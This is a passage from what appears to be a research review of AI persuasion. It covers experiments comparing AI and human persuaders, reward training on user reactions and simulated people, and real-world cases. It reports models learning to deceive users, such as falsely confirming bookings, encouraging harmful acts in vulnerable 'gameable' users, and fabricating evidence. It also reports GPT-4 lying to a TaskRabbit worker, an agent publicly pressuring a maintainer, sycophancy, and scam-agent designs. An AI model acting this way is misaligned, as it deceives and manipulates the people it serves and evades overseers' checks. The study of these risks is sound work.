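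The coached debaters, by contrast, received something like interactive training. In two four-hour sessions, they used a tool that showed how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, let them practise against the AI, and showed what the AI would have said in their place. Afterwards they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more checkable claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only one point, which might be chance. This is weak evidence against learning from reactions in general, because each debater had feedback on only about 20 conversations, and one person's change of opinion is too noisy a signal to learn much from in so few.

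### Human length and human speed

The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and spent about 95 seconds on each, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. In the second study the researchers therefore added a version of the AI that had to write about as much as the debaters and wait about as long before replying. With these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0.

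The restriction cut the number of checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Participants rated the restricted AI about 12 points lower for the strength of its arguments and for how much they had learned, but only about 7 points lower for making them feel understood. They also found it more human. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims predicted 89% of the variation in persuasion. Once the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, the difference between AI and people was no longer significant.

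The claims did not have to be true to persuade. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. How much participants thought their partner had invented was almost unrelated to how much it actually had (r = 0.05).

It is less clear why more claims persuade more. Each one might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that a particular person finds convincing. People may also take a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. If persuasion depends on finding the right argument, learning from people's reactions might help a system a great deal, because it could find that argument sooner and persuade with fewer words. Such learning would help less if only the number of claims matters.

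### How general is the advantage over people?

Other comparisons are less favourable to AI. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled studies that compared messages from language models with messages from people, and found practically no difference in persuasiveness. The average effects differed by 2% of a standard deviation (Hedges' g = 0.02, with a plausible range from −0.048 to 0.093).

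To compare this with the later results, we can convert it to points on a 0 to 100 opinion scale. If opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points, the pooled difference is half a point and the top of the range is 2.3 points. The AI's lead of 8.2 points over ordinary online workers is far above that range. The meta-analysis came out before the debater experiments had finished, and it says that differences may exist in particular settings. Its average over many studies is therefore compatible with a large advantage for recent models that can hold a long conversation and are instructed to fill it with facts.

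In some settings, language models keep their advantage even over people who are paid to persuade. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) points to a different mechanism for this advantage, the use of maximisers, which are words that express complete conviction. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this explanation on their own data and found that it did not account for the AI's lead, since their models used fewer maximisers than people did. The advantage may have different sources in different tasks.

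### From opinions to signatures and donations

Changing someone's answer on an opinion scale is the easiest of the three levels of influence. The petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues also measured action, using 14,779 British adults and eight real petitions on subjects from nuclear disarmament to animal welfare. A conversation of about seven minutes made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign in the first study and 19.7 points more likely in the second. The experiments found no correlation between effects on opinion and effects on action.

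The fact-based instruction that was among the best at changing opinions was the worst of eight at getting signatures, although it still raised signing by 16.2 points. The best instruction let the model mix all the other strategies and raised signing by 23.7 points. The second best, at 21.2 points, was based on implementation intentions, a psychological technique in which people plan when and how they will act. Because the strategies differed by less than eight points, the researchers suggested that the difficulty of getting people to start a conversation may limit influence more than the choice of technique does.

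On this evidence, a reward model that predicts changes in opinion could train a persuader for the wrong outcome. A developer who wanted signatures or money would need data on signatures or money, which are rarer than opinions and harder to collect in large numbers.

The 2026 contest with canvassers included such a test. Claude Opus 4.6 competed against 18 canvassers from a fundraising firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children over seven years. After a ten-minute conversation, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with a control group, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. The AI persuaded more people to give, and their gifts were larger on average.

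So AI was much better than people at both changing opinions and getting donations, even though the prompt that works best for one may not work best for the other. The donation prompt also told the model to give facts, but about what a donation would achieve. Giving away a pound of somebody else's money is a small sacrifice, and the experiment doesn't show whether AI would keep its lead when asking for a monthly payment or a password.

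### Influence without an instruction to persuade

Unlike most of these experiments, *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) did not instruct the model to persuade. Its 616 British participants rated whether feminism had not gone far enough or had gone too far, on a scale from 0 to 10. Some then spent about ten minutes talking aloud with GPT-4o. Depending on the group, the model had instructions to hold one of the two positions if it was tenable, or to hold no position. A control group recorded their own views without talking to a model.

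People who spoke to the model that argued feminism had not gone far enough moved about a tenth of the scale in that direction. The model that argued the opposite moved people less than half as much. The model without an assigned position also moved people 0.37 points out of 10 towards "not far enough". A chat assistant can therefore shift opinions when nobody has asked it to, presumably because of leanings it acquired in training. The researchers caution that good arguments for one side of this question may be more common in the models' training text.

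In the same experiment, GPT-4o was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered participants or avoided real disagreement, in 87% to 98% of the conversations. Sycophancy was not associated with any change of opinion, but it was associated with participants liking the conversation more, feeling that the model agreed with them and finding it more persuasive. Ratings can therefore reward conversations that feel persuasive but don't change opinions. However, very few conversations lacked sycophancy, which left little to compare, and the researchers had not assigned it at random.

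In a Google DeepMind study of harmful manipulation, Akbulut and colleagues tested a chat assistant on 10,101 people in three countries. The assistant used manipulative cues in 30.3% of its responses when instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8% when given only a hidden goal. A model can evidently use these methods without having practised them on anyone. But more cues did not reliably mean more success, so a system would still have to learn which ones work, and on whom. Training on people's reactions could teach it that.

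### What remains after some months

In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again, five to ten months after their conversations with debaters, canvassers, online workers or AI. Among the 2,782 who rated their policies again, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. About 14% of the AI's original effect remained, compared with 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect after one month in the 2025 experiments. Participants in the donation study received a new £1 bonus, and those who had talked to the AI donated about as much as everyone else.

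The remaining 1.9 points suggest that some participants had changed their minds, since people who only wanted to please the researchers would probably not remember to do so months later. But an effect that fades this much matters most if the conversations continue. The researchers have not tested whether the effects of repeated conversations would add up or whether people would stop listening.

Success in a 14-minute conversation also doesn't predict which kind of system would be more persuasive over a longer period. A persuader doesn't need to build trust with a stranger who is paid to chat, and the conversation ends before the persuader could benefit from waiting or from remembering a refusal. A system that had learned these skills from months of people's reactions would have had no chance to use them there.

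## What do models learn when trained on people's reactions?

People's reactions are expensive to collect. Beth Barnes estimated that $100 million would buy some 30 million ten-minute conversations with people paid $20 an hour. A system that learned purely by trial and error would use these up quickly. If about a quarter of conversations succeeded, it would need about 60,000 of them to distinguish two tactics whose success rates differ by one percentage point. The $100 million would pay for about 500 such comparisons, at $200,000 each.

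Live feedback comes from people who talk to the model while it is learning, so it records how they respond to that model's own words, including tactics no earlier model tried. A company with millions of users gets this feedback almost for free, although often in sparse forms such as Meta's hearts. Collecting it also exposes people to the model's mistakes.

Developers can reuse recorded feedback from past conversations as often as they like, usually by training a reward model on it, as in the British political experiments. But the feedback covers only what earlier speakers said. Once training has changed the language model's replies, the reward model has to extrapolate, and the language model may learn to exploit the resulting errors.

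Feedback from a user simulator takes only computing time to produce and hurts nobody, but what works on the simulator may not work on people.

### Training on thumbs-up clicks

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tests what a chatbot learns from simulated users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The chatbot started as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat assistant with safety training. Llama-3-8B-Instruct also played the users and decided which replies they liked, except in one setting, where the researchers used GPT-4o-mini because they found it more realistic.

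In each round of training, the current model talked to simulated users, and the researchers kept the conversations that got especially good or bad feedback. A method called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization then made replies like the good ones more likely and replies like the bad ones less likely. Most preference training needs two replies to the same message, but this method needs only a good or bad label, which clicks provide. The rounds continued with the updated model until the users' satisfaction stopped rising.

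| Setting | What the simulated user brings | What earned good feedback | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy chat | A strong wish to do something harmful, such as taking drugs | Support for the wish | To encourage it, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking help | A request for a ticket, which the booking tool fails to buy | Not hearing about the failure | To claim that the booking had worked, or to talk the user out of the trip |
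| Advice on an action | Doubt about trying something harmful, such as smoking | Trying it and enjoying it | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Political questions | A question that reveals the user's opinion | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Before training, the model almost never gave harmful replies in the therapy and booking settings. Such replies appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme, even though the model explored only through random variation in its own output. Google's Gemma-2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, changed in the same way.

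These conversations lasted one or two exchanges. The researchers also tried rewarding results up to ten steps ahead, which in theory should encourage more manipulation, but training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not clearly increase. The experiment therefore provides evidence about tactics within a single conversation, but little about sustained influence.

### A vulnerable minority

Not everyone who confides in a chatbot would reward bad advice, so the researchers ran the therapy setting again with two groups of users. Most users now rewarded appropriate advice, but a minority, whom the researchers called gameable, still rewarded encouragement. The descriptions of these users implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. When only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage them and to advise everyone else properly. This strategy earns the most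 reward because it wins the approval of both groups.

The model trained with 2% gameable users scored the same as the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, probably because those tests lack the cues that trigger its bad behaviour.

Critics on LessWrong objected that describing some users as gullible had in effect told the model whom to manipulate. Micah Carroll, one of the two lead authors, agreed that the descriptions were a poor design choice. But he thought they had made the harmful behaviour harder to produce, because a safety-trained model starts out more careful with someone described as gullible. In follow-up experiments without that label, models still found the gameable users and learned the harmful behaviour slightly faster. The study had no real users, so it doesn't show how many people would reward a chatbot for harming them.

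As one remedy, Williams and colleagues mixed standard safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy chats, but it improved the model's scores on safety benchmarks, so a developer who relied on those scores would have been falsely reassured.

They also had GPT-4o-mini judge each conversation and veto the harmful ones before training, which helped in some settings. In the booking setting, it stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model then learned to raise doubts about the trip, which the judge was less likely to catch. In the therapy and political settings, the judge removed most of the harmful conversations, but the model could still learn harmful behavior from the borderline cases that got through.

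When the researchers let a trained model write private notes before replying, it almost always used them to justify the harmful reply as good for the user. A supervisor who read the notes would have found few admissions of bad intent.

### Convincing human evaluators

Williams and colleagues cited a study with human evaluators, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), as support for their result. In it, Wen and colleagues trained models with rewards that stood in for human approval. The models answered questions about long passages and wrote programs, and people had a few minutes to judge whether each answer was correct. Training made the answers more convincing but not more accurate. After training, evaluators accepted wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programs.

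This evidence is weaker than it looked. Carroll wrote that his group had to spend far more than 25 hours when it tried to build on the study. In a later post, the group questioned whether the study's evidence was valid and reported faults in the code that made the training setup unrealistic and easy to exploit. When the group corrected these faults in one of the experiments, the effect did not appear. Raters can still reward an answer for sounding right, but this study no longer establishes how readily a model learns to take advantage of that.

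### Feedback from real users

On Chai, a commercial chatbot platform, Irvine and colleagues tested the engagement-trained reward model described earlier with groups of 10,000 new users a day. Choosing replies by predicted engagement lengthened the average conversation by up to 70%, and for a model with six billion parameters it raised the share of users who came back by more than 30%. Getting people to return is a change in behaviour that a persuader would need. The experiment did not measure whether the chatbot changed anything else about its users.

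The GPT-4o update of April 2025 is the best-documented case of a model getting worse when its developer rewarded users' approval. According to OpenAI, the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI believed that several changes, including a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. In some cases the model's memory of earlier conversations made the sycophancy worse.

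OpenAI's automated tests and a trial with a small group of users had looked good. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no pre-release test for sycophancy and went ahead with the release. Because OpenAI changed several things at once, outsiders can't tell how much of the effect came from the clicks.

### Was the flattery there already?

Some researchers doubt that reinforcement learning is the main source of flattery. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Perez and colleagues (2022) measured how often a model repeats back its user's stated opinions. A model trained only to predict text did this about as often as the same model after 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning. They suggest that models learn this from internet text, where people often talk to others who agree with them.

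Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind also found sycophancy in large text predictors (*Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, 2023). It increased when they trained the models on example instructions, a step that involves no rewards. On one of Perez's tests, OpenAI's older text predictors did not flatter, but some of their instruction-trained successors did, both with and without reinforcement learning.

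*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) gives evidence for both sides. Claude 2 already flattered users when its reinforcement learning began, and some kinds of flattery then increased. For example, its tendency to adjust feedback on a piece of writing to match the user's opinion of it rose from about 20% to 30%. But some kinds of flattery fell when the researchers used the preference model from that training to pick the best of many candidate replies.

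The early results are not conclusive, for two reasons. Since about 2023, the training data for text predictors has included many chatbot transcripts, so flattery that appears in a new model before reinforcement learning may have come from reinforcement learning in an older one. The early studies also mostly used paid raters' preferences as the reward, and paid raters are a weaker source of pressure than a product's own users.

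The objection fits Williams's political results, where the model often agreed with users before training and did so even more afterwards. It does less to explain the false booking confirmations and the encouragement aimed at particular users, both of which were almost absent before training. Models may learn a general habit of agreeing with people from reading text, while reward determines how far they take it and whom they target.

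### Simulated shoppers, voters and jurors

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two models with about eight billion parameters each to write sales pitches, campaign speeches and social media posts. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of different characters, who read competing versions and chose between them. One training method taught the models to reproduce the winning text, and the other also taught them to predict what the audience had thought of each version.

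The models became somewhat more successful and much less honest. In the results that El and Zou highlight, sales rose by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14.0%. Vote share rose by 4.9% and disinformation by 22.3%. Engagement with posts rose by 7.5% and disinformation in them by 188.6%, although the models were instructed to stay truthful.

Training a model to reproduce winning text is similar to what the British researchers did when they trained models on successful political conversations with real people, which added almost nothing. Simulated readers probably vary less from day to day than real people do, which would make their choices easier to learn from.

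*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) studies the same problem in more detail, using 1,221 criminal trials held at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. The model plays the prosecutor and has three turns to convince a juror, played by a larger model. After each turn, the juror states a probability of conviction. The reward is how far that probability moves, plus a small bonus for using the correct format. Each case comes with a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could count the claims that the prosecutor invented.

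A model with four billion parameters raised a stubborn juror's probability, which began at 10%, by 49 points before training and 86 points after it. Fabrications rose from about one per trial to more than six. The trained models also fabricated more when selling houses or giving nutrition advice, tasks they had not been trained on.

Some of the inventions were mistakes rather than lies. When asked whether an invented claim was true, later versions of each model were worse at recognising it as false. After further training to spot inventions, the models could do so almost perfectly, but they still used just as many dishonest or coercive tactics.

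Subtracting 0.3 from the reward for each dishonest or coercive tactic cut the use of these tactics by more than half. It also limited the gain in persuasiveness, and the two models ended only 26% to 27% more persuasive than they began. Results improved when the researchers also gave the models a list of permitted tactics and some honest arguments, written by a stronger model, to imitate.

Some of what the prosecutors learned may work only on an AI juror. One common phrase was "I urge you to update your belief", which suits a listener who has to report a number after every speech. Made-up evidence may also work less well on people, since telling a model to invent evidence did not make it more persuasive in the British experiments.

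### Diplomacy and Among Us

Meta's CICERO (2022) plays Diplomacy, the board game that Kokotajlo used as a milestone for 2025. It combines a language model with a separate planner. The language model, which has 2.7 billion parameters, learned to write messages by predicting those in some 40,000 recorded games between people. The planner chose the moves and learned from simulated games by reinforcement learning, with the score as its reward. The language model then used the planned moves to guide its messages.

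Meta entered CICERO in 40 online games of Diplomacy against 82 people, where it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top tenth of those who had played more than once. However, its dialogue model had learned from written text, and only its planning model had learned through practice, which involved no conversation. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), Wongkamjan and colleagues concluded that CICERO won through strategy and was still limited at deceiving and persuading people.

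Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to play a game based on Among Us, in which a crew has to work out which member is an impostor. They rewarded the model when its messages made the other players more confident about who the real impostor was. It learned to accuse suspects and cite evidence without any human examples, and it won twice as often as models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. All the players were AI systems. Because the reward depended on moving others towards the truth, the model had less reason to mislead its team than the Old Bailey prosecutors had to mislead the juror.

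### A reward for every change of mind

The method in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, which rewards a persuader at every turn, measures the simulated person's belief by questioning them in a copy of the conversation, which the software then discards. It puts three yes-or-no questions: whether the persuader understands their worries, whether the persuader is persuasive, and whether they feel more open than before. For each one, the software subtracts the simulator's probability of answering "no" from its probability of answering "yes". The average of the three is the belief Bₜ, and the reward for the turn is

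rₜ = (Bₜ − Bₜ₋₁) / 2

The persuader's reward for each reply is half the change in belief, so a reply that moves the belief from −0.6 to 0 receives 0.3. Over a whole conversation these rewards add up to half the total change in belief, so the persuader gains nothing by prolonging the conversation. It also receives a final reward of 3 for full acceptance, 1 for conditional acceptance, −1 for no decision and −3 for rejection, which gives it a reason to ask for a decision. A judge's score for strategy is added to the final reward.

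The table shows how often simulated people fully accepted the proposal in 120 new scenarios. All the trained persuaders started from the same four-billion-parameter model.

| Persuader | Full acceptance |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, with instructions but no extra training | 25.8% |
| Trained on changes in belief only | 19.2% |
| Trained on the final result and the judge's mark | 35.8% |
| Trained on all of these, with changes in belief at half weight | 52.5% |
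| Trained on all of these, with changes in belief at full weight | 30.0% |

The best model also learned, without being told to, to ask questions first. About 80% of its opening messages contained an open question about the other person's concerns, and it moved on to detailed plans and requests for commitment later. In the MindGames experiments, o1-preview didn't ask before telling until its instructions pushed it to. The skill also worked on simulators the model had not trained with. The model won full acceptance from 75% of those played by GPT-5.6 Luna and 45% of those played by Claude Haiku 4.5.

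The planned training amounted to about 14,400 conversations, with two passes through 1,800 scenarios and four attempts at each. At Barnes's wage, the same number of ten-minute chats with people would cost about $48,000. Money is a smaller obstacle to practising on people than the fact that a person cannot have the same conversation four times and that nobody can read a person's probabilities after each reply.

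Companies are already applying similar methods to sales. Researchers at the Chinese delivery company Meituan and several universities trained a sales agent on simulated customers (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026, *Harmonizing Dense and Sparse Signals in Multi-turn RL*). They built the simulator partly from 10,000 real conversations. The agent earned one reward at the end of each conversation for making a sale without breaking the rules, and smaller rewards at every turn for avoiding repetition and keeping messages short.

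Adding such rewards together let the large, unpredictable reward for a sale outweigh the small ones, so the researchers rescaled each kind separately before combining them. The agent made a sale in 24.4% of simulated conversations, compared with 22.9% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 22.2% after training on example dialogues alone. The gain is small, and the researchers do not report testing the agent with real customers.

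The simulator's sales rates reportedly matched those in real calls, with a correlation of 0.97 across 50 combinations of product and customer type. That is good evidence that it can predict which offers sell. But to train a persuader, the simulator must also predict which of two replies to the same customer would work better, which is harder and is not tested by the correlation.

*Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation* (2026) uses a reward based on a simulated person's intention to give, the donation itself, and whether they later change their mind. Including changes of mind in the reward reduced the number of simulated people who agreed to donate and then backed out. The paper leaves tests with real people to future work.

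### How simulated people differ from real ones

Chat assistants are poor stand-ins for customers, because their training has made them helpful, clear and patient. *TRACER* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) compared them with real users of a mobile app who chatted with businesses. In 51% of the test conversations, the real user gave the business their contact details. When ordinary models played the users, the share ranged from 6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 80% for Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro. A model trained to persuade these simulated users would find that almost every approach fails with Claude and most succeed with Doubao.

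TRACER is a simulator trained on real chats. Training rewarded it for matching the recorded customer's final level of interest and the way that interest rose and fell during the chat. Its simulated users gave their details 50.5% of the time, and people asked to tell its conversations from real ones did no better than chance. It also ranked seven AI assistants by persuasiveness in nearly the same order as human role-players did (a rank correlation of 0.955), though the role-players were not actually looking to buy anything. Using TRACER to train a persuader is planned but has not yet been done.

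*MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in customer-service tasks. An agent built on GPT-5.5 completed 63.6% of the tasks with real users, but 82% to 84% when leading models played the users. The paper's user simulator learned from human conversations, people's reports of why they had written each message, and practice at 13 awkward habits, such as hiding a goal or changing demands midway.

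They then trained agents on it, rewarding them for completing the task. These agents scored an average of 29.5 across nine simulated users not encountered in training, compared with 26.1 for agents trained on GPT-5.5. Adding coaching notes based on the simulated user's private thoughts raised the average to 31.1. No real people took part in this last test.

Those projects measured how customers behave. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) measured how people's beliefs change by asking participants to rate a claim from 0 to 100 after each message from GPT-5. This is the closest human equivalent of the three hidden questions. Of 84 people whose ratings the researchers grouped by pattern, 44 hardly changed their ratings. The other 40 made large changes early, then partly reversed them. Rewarding a model only for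 early changes would overstate its lasting effect on the second group and teach it little from the first.

Ordinary language models did not reproduce these patterns. An AI judge scored the human likeness of their behaviour at about 65 out of 100, compared with 80 for the real participants and 81 for a simulator that kept an explicit network of related beliefs and updated it after every argument. A deliberately naive persuader gained ground when the simulator was an ordinary model and lost ground when it was the belief network. Swapping simulators also changed which of several leading models was most persuasive. The researchers have not trained a persuader on their simulator.

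### Does practice on simulated people carry over?

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) ran the clearest test with real people in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, though they tested helpfulness rather than persuasion. They trained copies of one small assistant with different simulated users, keeping everything else the same. AI judges scored the quality of the assistant's answers in each conversation, and the score served as the reward. Then 283 people talked to the resulting assistants and chose between them.

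One simulator was a chat model told to act as a user. The assistant trained with it earned steadily higher rewards during training, but real people preferred it to the untrained version only 51% of the time, about chance. The other simulator was trained to predict what real users wrote in a large collection of chatbot conversations. People preferred the assistant trained with that one to the untrained version 58% of the time. On an automated benchmark, making the simulator larger produced better assistants only when it had been trained on real users. The advantage of that simulator was greatest in open-ended work such as creative writing and disappeared in mathematics and programming, where the answer matters more than the exchange. Persuasion is closer to open-ended work, so training a model to persuade probably depends heavily on how realistic the simulator is.

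How the reward is produced may also matter. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), assistants rewarded by the simulated user's own satisfaction did better than those scored by a separate judge, and training them took much less computing. They were tested on an automated benchmark, so whether people would notice the difference is unknown.

None of these projects has shown that persuasive skill gained on simulated people carries over to real ones. The models trained as prosecutors, sellers and fundraisers have faced only other models. Training on records of real people's reactions has improved results with real people in several cases: the British reward model made open models more persuasive to new participants, Meta's model earned more hearts, and the mental health chatbot Ash kept more of its users. So the evidence so far favours developers who hold such records,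 whether they train on them directly or use them to build a better simulator.

The missing experiment would be inexpensive. If a trained persuader and an untrained one differed as much as the two fundraising letters did, about 1,400 conversations would be enough to detect the difference. At Barnes's wage, those conversations would cost less than $5,000.

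## What have AI systems got people to do over time and in the world?

No AI persuader that researchers trained on simulated people has yet interacted with a real person for as long as an hour. Evidence about longer interactions comes from general chat assistants that researchers, companies and criminals have given a persona, a memory or a task.

### An hour of shared work

In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts each worked for about an hour with Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs code. They all practised causal inference, the branch of statistics used to estimate the effects of interventions. They had to estimate how much an advisory service had helped the farms in a fictional cooperative and recommend whether to expand or discontinue the service.

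The analysis involved four decisions, each with two defensible options: how to measure productivity, how to compare the farms, which farms to include and how to weight the data. Without the analysts' knowledge, a coin toss determined which option each analyst's agent would favour. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the researchers gave the agent a hidden instruction to argue honestly for its side, leave the data alone, and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8, a general model, and the researchers steered it with this instruction alone.

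The analysts chose the option their agent favoured 86% of the time, compared with an expected 50% if the agent had no effect. Obozrevatel's news report *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* gives the rate for each decision: 92% for the measure of productivity, 90% for the weights, 82% for the method of comparison and 81% for the choice of farms. If the decisions were independent, about 55% of analysts would have followed their agent on all four, compared with 6% by chance.

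Some analysts had already taken a side before their agent argued for one. They switched 60% of the time when the agent favoured the other option, but only 6% of the time when it agreed with them.

The agent was also randomly assigned a side on the final recommendation, but it had less influence there. About 54% of analysts recommended expansion when their agent favoured it, and 36% did when their agent opposed it. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, the full paper on the experiment, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin estimate the effect at 17 points, which might be chance (p = 0.069). By that stage the analysts had a result, which they could compare with a threshold of 3% to 4% higher productivity. But the earlier decisions had shaped that result. In an exploratory analysis, the agents' assigned sides predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or discontinue, whereas always guessing the more common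 answer would have been right 61% of the time. An agent that does most of the analysis can therefore affect the conclusion through small earlier choices, even where it has trouble arguing for that conclusion.

Few analysts seemed to notice. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated their agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and 15% mentioned the agent. About half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's, but the agent had influenced them about as much as it had the others.

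Experts also miss influences that have nothing to do with AI. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents listings with manipulated prices. The estate agents had seven to nine years of experience on average, but the prices affected their judgement as much as they affected the students' judgement. The students admitted that the prices had influenced them, while the estate agents mostly denied it.

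TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* makes a fair objection that following a sensible argument for a defensible option is not the same as giving up one's judgement. The experiment cannot distinguish analysts who were convinced from analysts who had no reason to argue. They had an hour, and nothing depended on the outcome because the cooperative whose advisory service was in question was fictional. The researchers had also made the agents' preferences stronger than they would normally be, and they registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started.

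The same article describes a July 2026 study that avoids the objection, because the AI's suggestions were wrong. Across five experiments, 3,132 people answered hard questions and could always say that they did not know. When they saw the AI's suggestions, they chose that option much less often, their accuracy fell to about a third of what it was without AI, and their confidence nearly doubled. Paying them for right answers and penalising wrong ones reduced the effect only slightly.

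### A week of messages

Frauds can last much longer than an hour. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) studied romance-baiting, in which criminals befriend or court a stranger by text message for weeks or months and then steer them to a fake cryptocurrency platform. They reproduced the friendship stage with 22 volunteers, who thought the study was about how people form relationships online.

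For seven days, each volunteer exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. One partner was a university employee with six hours of training, and the other was an AI agent that denied being an AI. On the last day, each partner tried to get the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI succeeded with 46% of volunteers and the human partners with 18%. Volunteers also reported trusting the AI more than the human partner, and sent it 70% to 80% of their messages.

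The agent used Claude 3.7 Sonnet for conversation and GPT-4o for summaries, and the researchers don't report training either model for the task. They wrote software to add what a chat assistant lacks for a long relationship. Every day it built a new prompt from the persona's life story, that day's agenda, summaries of the previous days and the last 20 messages. It also split long replies into bursts, added typing errors and delays, and sent a casual message after a long silence if a second model judged that the volunteer was open to talking. When the agent forgot a volunteer's name or introduced itself twice, claiming to be forgetful was enough to repair the damage.

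The agent's agenda came from scammers' playbooks and from chats with victims, though the agent itself had not learned from people's reactions. Human criminals had refined those playbooks by trial and error on real people. The model benefited from that practice through written instructions, as a text predictor benefits from a sales manual.

The difference in installations is about six people, ten against four. The two partners also recommended different apps, a productivity app and a puzzle app, and gave different reasons. The human partners lacked a real scammer's months of experience. The volunteers had promised to keep talking, whereas a real scammer loses many targets in the first few messages. Installing a free app is an action, but it requires little of the person.

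The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, has studied how people become attached to chatbots. In trials with about 3,500 participants, published in 2025, Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with its user. Over four weeks, people enjoyed the relationship-seeking chatbots less and less, but showed more signs of attachment and a stronger intention to seek AI companionship in future. Using the chatbots for a month did not clearly improve their psychological or social health. Moderately relationship-seeking chatbots produced more attachment than extreme ones.

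The researchers set each chatbot's warmth by adjusting the model's internal activity, so the chatbots had not learned from users' responses how to make people attached. The result still suggests that a model rewarded for how much people like each reply would get less reward over time for behaviour that makes them attached, while a model rewarded when people come back might get more. The trials measured feelings and intentions, and did not test whether attached users would do what the chatbot asked.

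### How scammers use chat assistants

Gressel and colleagues also interviewed 145 people who had worked in scam operations in Southeast Asia, most of them survivors of human trafficking. In one division of about 300 staff, 87% worked on making contact and building trust, nearly all by text and from scripts. The researchers began asking about AI in late 2024, and all 34 people they interviewed from then on said workers used ChatGPT every day, to translate and polish messages or to draft replies based on the victim's messages.

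None of them described a system that ran the friendship stage by itself. The main obstacle was cost, since trafficked workers were still cheaper than access to a model. Senior staff took over to ask for money, because a mistake at that point could waste weeks of work. So in the most profitable known use of AI for sustained influence, people still handle the most important step, the request for money.

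Some managers had started to collect the prompts that worked best and give them to their workers. Organisations can learn from people's reactions in this way, so a chat assistant could become steadily more effective without any change to its parameters or to how its developer trains it.

The operations also choose their targets. In the first few conversations, workers learn about a person's job, family, daily routine and investment experience, and they drop anyone who is poor, sceptical or slow to reply. Much of the operations' success may therefore come from finding the few people a given approach will work on.

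### Agents that contact strangers

Phishing messages imitate a trustworthy sender to get someone to click a link or reveal a password. In a 2024 trial, Fred Heiding and colleagues divided 101 participants into four groups, which received ordinary spam, emails by human experts, personalized emails that AI tools researched and wrote alone, or emails that the tools wrote with human help. About 54% of recipients clicked the link in both the emails the AI tools wrote alone and the human experts' emails, compared with 12% for ordinary spam. The tools used general chat models that had not been trained on data about who clicked. Clicking a link is a much smaller commitment than making a payment.

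The best-known case of an AI getting a stranger to do something dates from 2023. While testing GPT-4 before its release, the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, had it try to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. With some help from the researchers, the model asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for small paid jobs, to solve it. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model falsely said it had a vision impairment, and the worker sent the solution. GPT-4 had no training for this task.

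More recent agents have contacted people without supervision, and have achieved less. In February 2026, an autonomous agent submitted code to matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it. The agent then published a blog post accusing him of gatekeeping, but this public pressure did not get the code accepted.

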